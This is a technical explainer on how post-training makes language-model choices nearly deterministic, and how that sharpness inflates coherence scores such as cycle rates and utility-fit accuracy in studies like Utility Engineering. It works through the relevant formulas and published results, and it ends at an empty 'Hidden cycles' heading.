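# Near-deterministic choices as a confound in measuring the coherence of language model preferences

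## How the coherence of a model's preferences is measured

To find out what a large language model values, researchers often offer it two outcomes at a time, record which one it picks, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and check whether the choices are consistent with one another. If they are, the literature calls the model's preferences coherent, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number (higher for better), can represent them.

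A weakness of the usual tests is that they can give different coherence scores to two models that rank outcomes identically. For example, two models might both rank receiving $500,000 above receiving a kayak, and the kayak above $10. When choosing between adjacent outcomes in this ranking, one model picks the higher-ranked outcome 62% of the time and the other picks it 99% of the time. Over many recorded answers, the 62% model will contradict itself often and the 99% model hardly ever, so the tests score the 99% model as more coherent. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant tends to push models towards near-deterministic choices, so it can raise a coherence score without changing how the model ranks outcomes.

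### Choice probabilities, log-odds and scale

The basic method is the forced choice, a question that makes the model pick one of two options, usually by answering "A" or "B". The answer may change when the question is repeated, so researchers describe the model's choices on a given pair with a choice probability, p(x over y), which is the probability that it picks x when offered x and y. A probability below 100% does not imply irrationality. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that people, too, may choose differently when they meet the same tradeoff twice. Researchers have to decide how lopsided the distribution must be before it counts as a preference.

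Under basic decision theory, which has no such probabilities, preferences must be complete and transitive. Completeness requires that for any two outcomes the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A chooser who violates transitivity can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and a trader can then charge a small fee for each swap until the chooser is back at the original outcome with less money. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) treats this "money pump" as a practical risk for anyone who lets a model make economic decisions for them.

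If preferences over a list of outcomes like these meet both conditions, they have a utility function u, with u(x) greater than u(y) exactly when the chooser prefers x to y. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling or cubing them all gives an equally good utility function. The 62% model and the 99% model are therefore equally coherent by the textbook standard, and describing how they differ requires looking at where the probabilities come from.

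A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. The person running the model can first divide all the logits by a number τ, the temperature. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores and makes the top token more nearly certain; a high one flattens the distribution. In a forced choice only the tokens "A" and "B" matter, and when x stands under "A" and y under "B" the sum cancels out of the comparison:

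log( p / (1 − p) ) = ( logit of "A" − logit of "B" ) / τ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the choice, which is zero at 50% (indifference), 0.49 at 62% and 4.6 at 99%. It has no upper limit, so it separates near-certain choices that all look like "about 100%" as probabilities.

Buchanan and Foster prove that this sampling rule is exactly equivalent to a classical model from economics, in which a chooser adds random noise to the utility of each option and takes whichever total comes out higher. The logits play the part of the utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. They then suppose that the logits are a stable utility multiplied by some constant, plus a term that is the same for every option in the prompt and so drops out. This gives the form on which much of the later argument rests:

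p(x over y) = σ( s( u(x) − u(y) ) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The scale factor s converts differences in utility into log-odds, and it equals the model's own constant divided by the temperature. If the utilities of the $500,000, the kayak and the $10 are one unit apart in both models, then s is 0.49 for the 62% model and about nine times larger for the 99% model. Log-odds add up along the ranking, so the 62% model chooses the $500,000 over the $10 about 73% of the time, and the 99% model does so 99.99% of the time.

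The link between logits, temperature and log-odds follows algebraically for any model that samples in this way. It is a hypothesis, however, that the logits reflect one stable utility, multiplied by the same constant in every prompt. Buchanan and Foster found this only partly true of the twelve models they tested on investment choices. The order of preference stayed fairly stable from menu to menu, but the strength of a preference could shift when an option was moved to another position or a plainly worse third option was added. Experiments of this kind also cannot separate s from u, because choices depend only on their product. A model with strong preferences and a lot of noise therefore gives the same probabilities as a model with weak preferences and little noise.

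### The procedure of Utility Engineering

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025) set the pattern for much of this work. The researchers wanted to find out whether language models have value systems or merely repeat scattered biases from their training text. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some are trivial ("You receive a kayak"), while others are serious, such as global poverty falling by 10%, an asteroid devastating the Earth, or a group of AIs gaining citizenship in Japan.

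The prompt describes two of these as observations about the state of the world, labels them A and B, asks which implied state the model would prefer, and tells it to answer with only the letter. For most experiments, the team ran each prompt ten times at the default temperature of 1.0, after checking that other temperatures barely changed the fitted utilities. They then swapped the two options and ran it ten more times, a step called order averaging. A model that always answers "A", whichever option it labels, gets a choice probability of one half, which fits the team's view that this habit expresses indifference. With twenty answers per pair, the recorded choice probability can change only in steps of 5 percentage points, which is coarse but, by their account, fine enough to determine the utilities.

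Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to collect twenty answers for each. Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 pairs, according to the version of the study they presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025. An algorithm picked most of these as it went along, favouring outcomes that seemed close in utility and that it had not yet compared much.

To these data they fitted a utility model, a statistical model that gives each option a number and predicts choices from the differences. Theirs is a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and variance v, and the chooser takes whichever outcome happens to come out higher:

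P(x over y) = Φ( ( μ(x) − μ(y) ) / √( v(x) + v(y) ) )

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same S-shape as σ above. Fitting adjusts the means and variances, 1,000 numbers in all, until the predicted probabilities match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The Bradley–Terry model, the common alternative, is the logistic form with the scale absorbed into the utilities. Scale also matters in the Thurstonian model, because if all the means move apart while the variances stay fixed, the choice probabilities move further from 50% but the ranking stays the same.

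*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that all models of this family assume the underlying preferences are coherent and attribute any circular choices to noise, so fitting one does not by itself test coherence. The test is how well the fitted model performs, and Mazeika and colleagues examined this and two other things.

The simplest of their scores is average confidence. A pair on which the model's choices split 90% to 10%, in either direction, counts as 90% confident, and an even split counts as 50%, the lowest possible value. They use this score as a stand-in for completeness, reasoning that a model with views about more things will be indifferent less often.

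The transitivity test uses random triples of outcomes from the data and computes the probability that the preferences among them form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The cycle rate is the share of triples on which the recorded choices form a cycle. Noise in the choices raises this rate. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes and chooses each one over the next 62% of the time. With one answer recorded per pair, the logistic form implies a cycle about 21% of the time. If the model instead chooses each outcome over the next 99% of the time, the implied rate is about 1 in 5,000.

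The last score, utility model accuracy, is how often the fitted utilities agree with the model's choices on randomly chosen pairs held out from the fit. The team reduced the model's recorded choices on each pair to the option it chose more often, so a 55% preference counts the same as a 100% preference.

### What the study found

All three scores improved as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues describe scale as model size, but their plots use accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, as a rough gauge of capability. As MMLU accuracy increased, average confidence rose (correlation 0.87), the logarithm of the cycle probability fell (−0.79), and utility model accuracy rose (0.76). They report that the cycle probability drops below 1% in the largest models. They concluded from these results that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense, and then used the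 fitted utilities to make more striking claims, including that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The conference version adds a comparison between GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and a simulated chooser that answers "A" or "B" by coin toss.

| Score | GPT-4o | Coin-tossing chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Cycle probability | about 2.5% | about 33% |
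| Utility model accuracy | 92.0% | 50.3% |

The coin-tosser scores 58.7% on confidence rather than 50% because twenty tosses rarely split ten to ten; the expected value is about 58.8%. Its cycle probability is higher than the one in four expected from three independent tosses, presumably because of how the triples were drawn or how ties were treated. GPT-4o scores 2.5%, so the figure of under 1% does not hold for every large model.

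The paper stated that the rise in confidence left open whether the preferences were "coherent or merely random arrangements", and offered the cycle count and the utility fit as the evidence that would settle the question.

### Sharpness and coherence

Sharpness and coherence are different properties that are easy to confuse. Sharpness, which some papers call decisiveness, is how far the choice probabilities lie from one half. The usual measure is the mean of |2p − 1| over pairs, where p is the probability of choosing a given option in the pair. It is 0 for a chooser who is always indifferent and 1 for one who always makes the same choice between the same two options. A choice at 62% contributes 0.24 and a choice at 99% contributes 0.98. Average confidence measures the same quantity on a scale from 50% to 100%, so GPT-4o's 90.3% is a sharpness of about 0.81. Coherence is how well all the choices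 fit one ranking or one utility function, whatever their sharpness.

Sharp choices and a consistent ranking can each occur without the other. A chooser that settles each pair by a coin toss and repeats that choice every time has a sharpness of 1 but no ranking. The cycle count and the utility fit would both reveal this, because about a quarter of its triples would form cycles and fitted utilities would predict its held-out choices no better than chance. *Utility Engineering* has good evidence on this point. A model whose held-out choices agree with a single list of utilities 92% of the time is following something close to a ranking, and sharp answers alone could not have produced that agreement.

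The same tests do much worse on the 62% model, which is the opposite case. Its ranking is perfect, but its recorded answers contain cycles, and a utility model will mispredict some of the answers purely by chance. The coin-tossing baseline doesn't reveal this, because a coin-tosser lacks both sharpness and coherence. So when one model scores 92% and a smaller one scores 75%, the smaller model may have a worse-ordered set of preferences, or it may have an equally good ordering and a smaller s. The same ambiguity affects the whole trend with model size, because sharpness rises on the same axis as the two coherence scores and has the tightest correlation with MMLU of the three.

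Later studies have kept the same two measures and the same ambiguity. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then carry out the chosen task, which answers the complaint that *Utility Engineering* only asked about hypothetical outcomes. They define coherence by the probability that a random triple forms a circle, and strength as the mean distance of the fitted choice probabilities from indifference. Both improved with capability. This replicates the earlier result on new material and with newer models, but both measures would be expected to improve whether the models' preferences were becoming better ordered or their choices were only becoming more deterministic.

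Some measures combine the two properties in one number. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the set-up of *Utility Engineering* to measure preference coherence and fits a Thurstonian model with the same fixed variance for every item. It reports "decisiveness" as the mean distance of the choice probabilities from one half over all 124,750 pairs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It computes these probabilities from the fitted utilities, not the raw answers. A chooser with near-deterministic answers but no consistent ranking would therefore score low, because no list of utilities could match its choices and the fitted values would stay close together. The 62% model would also score low, despite its perfect ranking.

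*Utility Engineering* tested no base models, which also limits what it can show about the source of the trend. A base model has only been pretrained to predict text. A post-trained model has also undergone instruction tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning to make it an assistant. The main text counts 18 open and 5 proprietary models and the appendix lists 33, but on either count all are chat models, from Llama 2 Chat to GPT-4o. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that pretraining data explains why the utilities of larger models resemble one another. Without a base model, they could not check what the choices looked like before post-training.

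## How post-training makes choices nearly deterministic

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its options. For a forced choice in which the model picks one option with probability p, it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, when the model is equally likely to pick either option, and 0 when it always picks the same one. On adjacent outcomes, the 62% model from the previous section has an entropy of 0.96 bits and the 99% model about 0.08 bits. With only two options, lower entropy always means greater sharpness, because both depend only on how far p is from 0.5.

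Entropy collapse is the loss of this spread during post-training. Several parts of post-training can cause it, and some of them also change the model's ranking of outcomes.

### Fine-tuning on single answers

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Training reduces the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the example response. If the prompt is a forced choice and the example answer is "A", the loss is 0.60 when the model picks "A" 55% of the time and 0.01 when it picks "A" 99% of the time. The loss never reaches zero, so every further step raises the log-odds of "A" a little more. A model trained long enough on one answer per prompt becomes nearly deterministic on those prompts, even if people would have split 55 to 45 on the same question.

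If the training data contained that split, with 55 examples answering "A" for every 45 answering "B", the loss would be lowest at p = 0.55 and training would settle there. The sharpening comes from the data and from how long training continues. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this with experiments in which fine-tuning had no built-in bias towards losing diversity. Depending on the model and the dataset, the result could also be more diverse than the target. In practice, lost diversity is the more familiar outcome. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) notes that entropy generally decreases when a model trains to convergence.

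### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The next stage is often reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The reward can come from a model of human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a weight λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

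objective = expected reward − λ × KL( new model ‖ reference model )

The distribution that maximises this has a simple form. Take each response's probability under the reference model, multiply it by exp(R/λ), where R is the response's reward, and divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a short proof, which starts by splitting the penalty into a bonus for entropy and a term that favours whatever the reference model already found likely. In a forced choice the total cancels, leaving:

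new log-odds = starting log-odds + ( R("A") − R("B") ) / λ

For example, suppose a model picks "A" 55% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.2. If "A" earns 0.5 more reward than "B" and λ is 0.1, the added term is 5. The log-odds rise to 5.2, and the model now picks "A" 99.5% of the time. Its entropy on this question falls from 0.99 bits to 0.05.

If "B" earns the extra 0.5 instead, the log-odds become −4.8 and the model picks "A" only 0.8% of the time. The model is about as decisive as in the first case, but it now favors the option the base model did not, so post-training can reverse existing preferences as well as rescale them.

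Suppose that the reference model's log-odds follow the form s(u(x) − u(y)), and that choosing outcome x always earns the same reward r(x), whatever the alternative. The formula then gives the new log-odds as the difference between s·u(x) + r(x)/λ and s·u(y) + r(y)/λ. The choices therefore still fit a utility function, although it may rank the outcomes differently. Training amounts to a larger scale s only if the rewards are proportional to the old utilities. If λ is very small, the choices depend almost entirely on the rewards. This derivation describes the optimum for prompts that training covered. Developers rarely train a model on whether it would prefer a kayak to $10, so how far the effect spreads to such questions has to be measured.

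GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. They give λ = 0.001 as an example of a penalty so weak that the optimum is effectively a single response. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.01 adds 10 to the log-odds, enough to push an even choice above 99.99%. They therefore see lost diversity as the result of optimising the objective correctly. When two responses earn equal reward, however, the formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so a 55% lean stays at 55%.

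*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every response the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but the probability may be too small for the response to appear in a small sample. In the worked example, the disfavoured answer keeps a probability of 0.5%, so a researcher who asks the question twenty times has about a 90% chance of getting the same answer every time.

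*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward near-deterministic choices to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the model learns to pick outcomes in proportion to their rewards. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, such a model would choose the better option 67% of the time. A model that started from an even choice and was trained on the KL objective with λ = 0.1 would choose it 99.3% of the time. Both models rank the options identically, and the difference in how often they choose the better one comes entirely from the training objective.

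### Updates that reinforce likely answers

Many recent training runs for reasoning models omit the KL penalty. They use policy-gradient methods in which the model answers each prompt several times and training raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average. An answer's advantage is its score minus that average.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived how a small update of this kind changes entropy. The change is approximately minus the covariance, across possible answers, between an answer's log-probability and the change in its logit. Under policy-gradient methods, the change in the logit grows with the advantage. Rewarding an answer the model already favours therefore lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare answer raises it.

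In a forced choice, any such rise in entropy is temporary. If "B" starts at 10% and keeps earning more reward than "A", entropy rises until "B" reaches 50% and then falls. The arithmetic is simplest for natural policy gradient, a variant that developers rarely use on language models because it is slow to compute. Each step increases the log-odds of "B" by the learning rate times the reward gap. More steps therefore have the same effect as lowering λ in the KL formula, and with no penalty the log-odds grow indefinitely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise derives that, under idealised learning dynamics, the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly during training.

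Cui and colleagues tested their account on 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models without a KL penalty on maths and coding problems whose answers could be checked automatically. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling to near zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps and 94% in the first 800. Accuracy improved at almost the same pace, and they could predict accuracy R from entropy H with a simple curve, R = −a·exp(H) + b. They describe this as the model trading entropy for reward, but add that studies with other models or training data have found different patterns.

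This trade helps explain why developers tolerate entropy collapse. When Cui and colleagues added a KL penalty, entropy stabilised but accuracy got worse. A tiny fraction of tokens accounted for most of the effect. The top 0.02% had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 overall. The researchers had more success when they applied a penalty only to tokens with high covariance. By the time entropy had levelled off under GRPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, it was more than ten times higher under their method. Average maths accuracy rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

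Entropy also depends on technical settings unrelated to which answer is better. Most of these algorithms clip each update, limiting how far it can raise or lower a token's probability. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the lower limit raised entropy and the upper limit lowered it even when rewards were random and so contained no information about the answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies clipping thresholds as one influence on entropy, along with the diversity of the training data and the use of answers from an earlier version of the model. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the number format used to store calculations. It also explains why entropy collapses under GRPO while two related algorithms, DAPO and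 GSPO, keep some, and it proposes methods that control entropy directly.

The amount by which post-training lowers entropy varies widely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps of one search agent's training. *CRISP* (2026), which trains a model on its own shortened reasoning, kept entropy nearly flat over 99 steps, from 0.33 to 0.29 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.33 to 0.32 in a 14-billion-parameter model. Two developers could therefore start from the same base model, reward the same answers, and end up with models that differ in entropy. A coherence test could then rank one model above the other because of a difference in clipping threshold. However, these entropy figures come from reasoning and agent tasks, so the size of any such effect on forced choices remains unmeasured.

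### Annotators' taste for typical text

Human ratings can sharpen a model even when they express no view on which answer is better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the lost diversity to typicality bias, the tendency of annotators to favour familiar text. They model the reward as:

R = true quality + α × log( probability under the base model ) + noise

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It uses 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tests whether the base model's probabilities help predict which response raters found more helpful. The estimate of α is 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. It should be about zero if raters had no preference for typical text.

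With this reward, the KL formula multiplies the starting log-odds by γ = 1 + α/λ, then adds the gap in true quality divided by λ. With α = 0.57 and λ = 0.1, γ is 6.7. If two answers are equal in true quality, a model that picks the better-liked outcome 62% of the time would move to about 96%. The log-odds of every such pair grow by the same factor, exactly as they would with a larger scale s. Of all the mechanisms, this one produces the purest form of the confound, because the model's choices become more deterministic while its ranking stays the same.

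The γ of 6.7 is only an illustration, because α depends on the units of the ratings and was estimated from whole responses. Applying that estimate to forced choices assumes that the bias extends to a bare "A" or "B". If it does, the bias would also amplify any existing habit of answering "A".

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several responses along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking directly, and reportedly recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may not contribute to the gain, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the method no better than simply asking for all the answers. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o reached 77.6% coverage with the original verbalized prompt and 92.8% with the plain request. With either prompt, post-trained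 models can still produce many alternatives that rarely appear when they give one answer at a time.

### Entropy over tokens, texts and final answers

Researchers use "entropy" and "diversity" to describe variation in a model's output at three levels. Token entropy is the uncertainty about the next token, averaged over the positions in a response. Text diversity is how much whole responses to the same prompt differ in wording or meaning. Answer entropy is the uncertainty about the final answer, however the model arrived at it. A coherence score is computed only from the recorded choices, so only answer entropy affects it directly.

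When a model replies with a single letter, its token entropy equals its answer entropy. When it reasons first, the two can be very different. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports that a model trained with GSPO had an average token entropy of 0.065 but an answer entropy of 4.878 on problems from the 2025 AIME, a maths competition. A little uncertainty at each of thousands of tokens can add up to widely varying final answers.

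Token entropy and answer entropy can even move in opposite directions. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that after reinforcement learning, some models were less certain about each token (higher token entropy) but more concentrated in their final answers (lower answer entropy). Measuring only token entropy would make these models appear less deterministic than before.

Average entropy also doesn't show which tokens changed. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that entropy fell most on tokens unrelated to the task's objective. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with DAPO and found that the highest-entropy positions stayed largely the same, with an overlap of over 86% at the end of training. Entropy tended to increase more at positions where it started higher. The near-zero entropy that Cui and colleagues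 measured on maths problems therefore supports their mechanism, but we can't use it to predict how close to deterministic a model's choice between a kayak and $10 will be.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) give the most detailed breakdown for whole texts in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* On 15 tasks, they compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters from Olmo 3, an open model family with a published checkpoint after each stage of training. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much these differed in meaning. They removed any reasoning first, so the measure covers only the final answers.

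The Think version was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and trained on examples from a broader range of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses) and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero versions skipped fine-tuning and DPO. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

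| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The same method had very different effects depending on the data and on what came before it. Reinforcement learning alone removed little variety of meaning across the many kinds of task that Karouzos and colleagues tested, while token entropy on the training problems collapsed to near zero in Cui and colleagues' runs. These results are compatible because entropy can collapse on the training problems without collapsing on every task.

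Text diversity is also an unreliable guide to whether a model has settled on one answer, because similar-sounding responses can take opposite sides. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity of meaning. Yet a separate classifier, which checks whether texts contradict each other, still found more contradiction than agreement among Think's responses. It found less contradiction than agreement among Instruct's responses, so Instruct's positions seem to have converged too.

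Forced-choice prompts often demand a letter and no explanation. Karouzos and colleagues tested a similar condition by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell by 18% to 32% on the five maths and coding tasks they list, but the lost diversity did not return. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights. Skipping the reasoning in a forced-choice prompt is therefore unlikely to restore the base model's spread of answers.

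Evidence on final answers is scarcer but more relevant. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning and grouped the responses by final answer. Answer entropy dropped noticeably at every level of difficulty, including on questions the base model almost never solved. On the harder questions, the trained model often concentrated on a wrong answer, so greater consistency did not imply greater accuracy.

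Wu and colleagues describe a case where training mostly made an existing ability more reliable. On hard graph-colouring problems, their main trained model succeeded 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the model it started from. With 2,048 attempts per problem, both models solved every problem.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) reports the measurements closest to a forced choice. It compares the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could see the model's next-move probabilities. West and Potts took these probabilities from the model's next-token distribution at temperature 1, similar to how one could get the probabilities of "A" and "B" in a forced choice. They recorded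 the probability of the most likely move, which is one third for a perfectly random player and 1 for a deterministic one.

The base models mostly stayed near 0.5. All the post-trained versions became more deterministic in some rounds than the base models ever did, and the larger Llama Instruct model sometimes came close to 1. The opponent exploited this determinism. The 70-billion-parameter base model's win rate was 15 percentage points below its loss rate, while Llama Instruct's was 50 points below. A version with only supervised fine-tuning did much better than Llama Instruct, with a gap of 21 points. However, these results concern moves in a game rather than preferences between outcomes. The post-trained models were also more deterministic after a win or a tie than after a loss, which a single scale factor s would not capture.

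West and Potts also asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and their answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base models' answers. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin.

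## Why sharper choices produce fewer preference cycles

A recorded cycle can come from circular preferences, or from a model with a perfect ranking whose answers vary from one occasion to the next. Near-deterministic choices almost eliminate the cycles caused by varying answers, but they don't eliminate those caused by circular preferences and can make them more frequent.

### The chance of a cycle on three options

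Suppose a researcher offers a model three options in pairs and records one answer per pair. The answers can form a cycle in two ways. The model can pick 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, or it can make the opposite choice each time. If the answers are independent, the chance of a cycle is the sum of two products:

P(cycle) = p₁₂ · p₂₃ · p₃₁ + p₂₁ · p₃₂ · p₁₃

p₁₂ is the probability that the model picks option 1 over option 2, and p₂₁ is 1 − p₁₂. In this example, the model ranks the options 1, 2, 3, with log-odds of 0.5 for 1 over 2, 0.5 for 2 over 3, and 1.0 for 1 over 3. The table shows the effect of increasing all three log-odds by the same factor.

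| Log-odds multiplied by | 1 over 2, and 2 over 3 | 1 over 3 | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 73.1% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 99.3% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 99.995% | 0.009% |

Every row has the same ranking and the same relative distances between the utilities, but the cycle rate falls by a factor of more than 2,000.

The two products in the formula are equal here because the log-odds add up along the ranking, as they do for any choices of the form σ(s(u(x) − u(y))). Under that form, a larger s always lowers the cycle rate. The first product includes the probability that option 3 beats option 1, which shrinks proportionally faster than the product of the other two probabilities grows. Once choices are sharp, the cycle rate is close to 2e^(−L), where L is the log-odds of the top option over the bottom one, so each extra unit of L removes almost two-thirds of the remaining cycles.

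The cycle rate drops less if log-odds are not additive. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) analyses several models of paired comparison, including one in which the better option wins with the same probability p however far apart the two options are. The cycle rate is then p(1 − p), which is 23.5% when p is 62.2% and 0.7% when p is 99.3%. Sharper choices still produce far fewer cycles, but 0.7% is about 74 times the rate in the last row of the table.

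### Cycles across a whole list

Studies of model preferences use hundreds of options, and most triples drawn from such a list contain options that are far apart. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects the number of cycles, using a simulated chooser whose options are evenly spaced, with log-odds of β between neighbours. When β is zero, every choice is random. As β rises, the choices approach certainty and the expected number of cycles falls steadily towards zero.

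The coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in 1940, equals 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the largest number possible for that many options. With 30 options and β = 0.3, so that the model picks the better of two neighbouring options 57% of the time, the coefficient is about 0.859, which corresponds to 158 cycles among the 4,060 triples, or 3.9%. If β is ten times larger, the expected number of cycles falls to 0.14, so most runs would contain none.

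Nearly all the cycles involve options close together in the ranking. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β, the expected number of cycles grows only in proportion to the number of options n, while the number of triples grows with n³. The cycle rate therefore falls roughly as 1/n² as the list extends in both directions. A researcher could lower a model's cycle rate without changing the model, by adding outcomes that are much better or much worse than the rest. The sampling algorithm in *Utility Engineering* favours pairs that are close in utility, which would raise the rate if the researcher drew triples from those pairs.

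### Counting majority answers

Researchers who ask each question several times can count cycles using the majority answers instead of single ones. For a pair with log-odds of 0.5, a single answer contradicts the model's ranking 38% of the time. The majority of ten answers, with ties broken at random, contradicts it about 22% of the time, and the majority of twenty does so 14% of the time.

For the three options in the table above, majority voting has the following effect on the cycle rate.

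| Answers per pair | Original log-odds | Log-odds multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 8.5% | below 0.001% |
| 20 | 3.0% | below 0.001% |

These figures assume that repeated answers are independent. Majority voting narrows the gap between the two models' cycle rates from about 20 percentage points to 8.5 with ten answers and 3 with twenty. But the ratio between the rates grows from about 18 to 1 with single answers to more than a million to one with ten. Mazeika and colleagues found cycle probabilities below 1% in their largest models. Both they and Wang and colleagues correlate capability with the logarithm of the cycle probability, so the ratio determines how far apart two models appear.

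### Repeatable answers without a ranking

These examples all assume that the model has a ranking. If it has none, making its choices more deterministic doesn't reduce cycles. Three options form three pairs. There are eight ways to answer them, and two are cycles. A model that answers at random every time, with equal odds, therefore has a cycle rate of 25%. A model that picks an answer for each pair once, with the same odds, and then always repeats it has the same cycle rate on average.

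A cycle rate of 25% is also close to the highest possible for a long list of options. Kendall and Babington Smith's formula gives a maximum of 27.6% of triples with 30 options and 25.2% with 500. Cycle rates well below 25%, like those in *Utility Engineering*, are therefore good evidence that a model's choices are not arbitrary.

Pokharel and colleagues treat repeatability and transitivity as independent properties. A method that ranks the options at random for each run never produces a cycle within a run, but its choices differ between runs. A method with a fixed set of circular choices gives the same result every time but is never transitive.

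They then tested three small post-trained models, from the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families, on records of people seeking housing support and patients arriving at an emergency department. The models chose which of two people should have priority, at a temperature of 0.1. When an answer depends on a single token, that temperature makes the log-odds ten times as large as at a temperature of 1. Even so, the consistency coefficients ranged from about 0.79 to 0.93, so roughly 2% to 5% of triples were cyclic.

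Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs on all four datasets, though sometimes by a trivial margin, but its choices were the least transitive on three of them. The contrast was clearest for families seeking housing. Agreement between Qwen's two rankings was 0.93 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.88 for each of the other models, yet about 5.2% of Qwen's triples were cyclic, compared with 3.4% of Llama's. This agreement doesn't measure sharpness alone, because each run used a different random sample of pairs and combined them into an overall ranking. But the results show that a model can produce a stable ranking while making many circular choices.

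The source of the remaining cycles is less clear. Pokharel and colleagues found that the cycle rate stayed about the same as the number of people grew, whereas it falls steeply for their simulated chooser. They conclude that the models' errors do not become rarer as the options get further apart, as the simulation assumes they do. However, they varied the number of people by drawing random subsets from one list, and a random subset has the same expected cycle rate as the full list, whatever process produced the choices. The flat trend is therefore compatible with both noise between close options and a fixed circular pattern.

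### Hidden cycles

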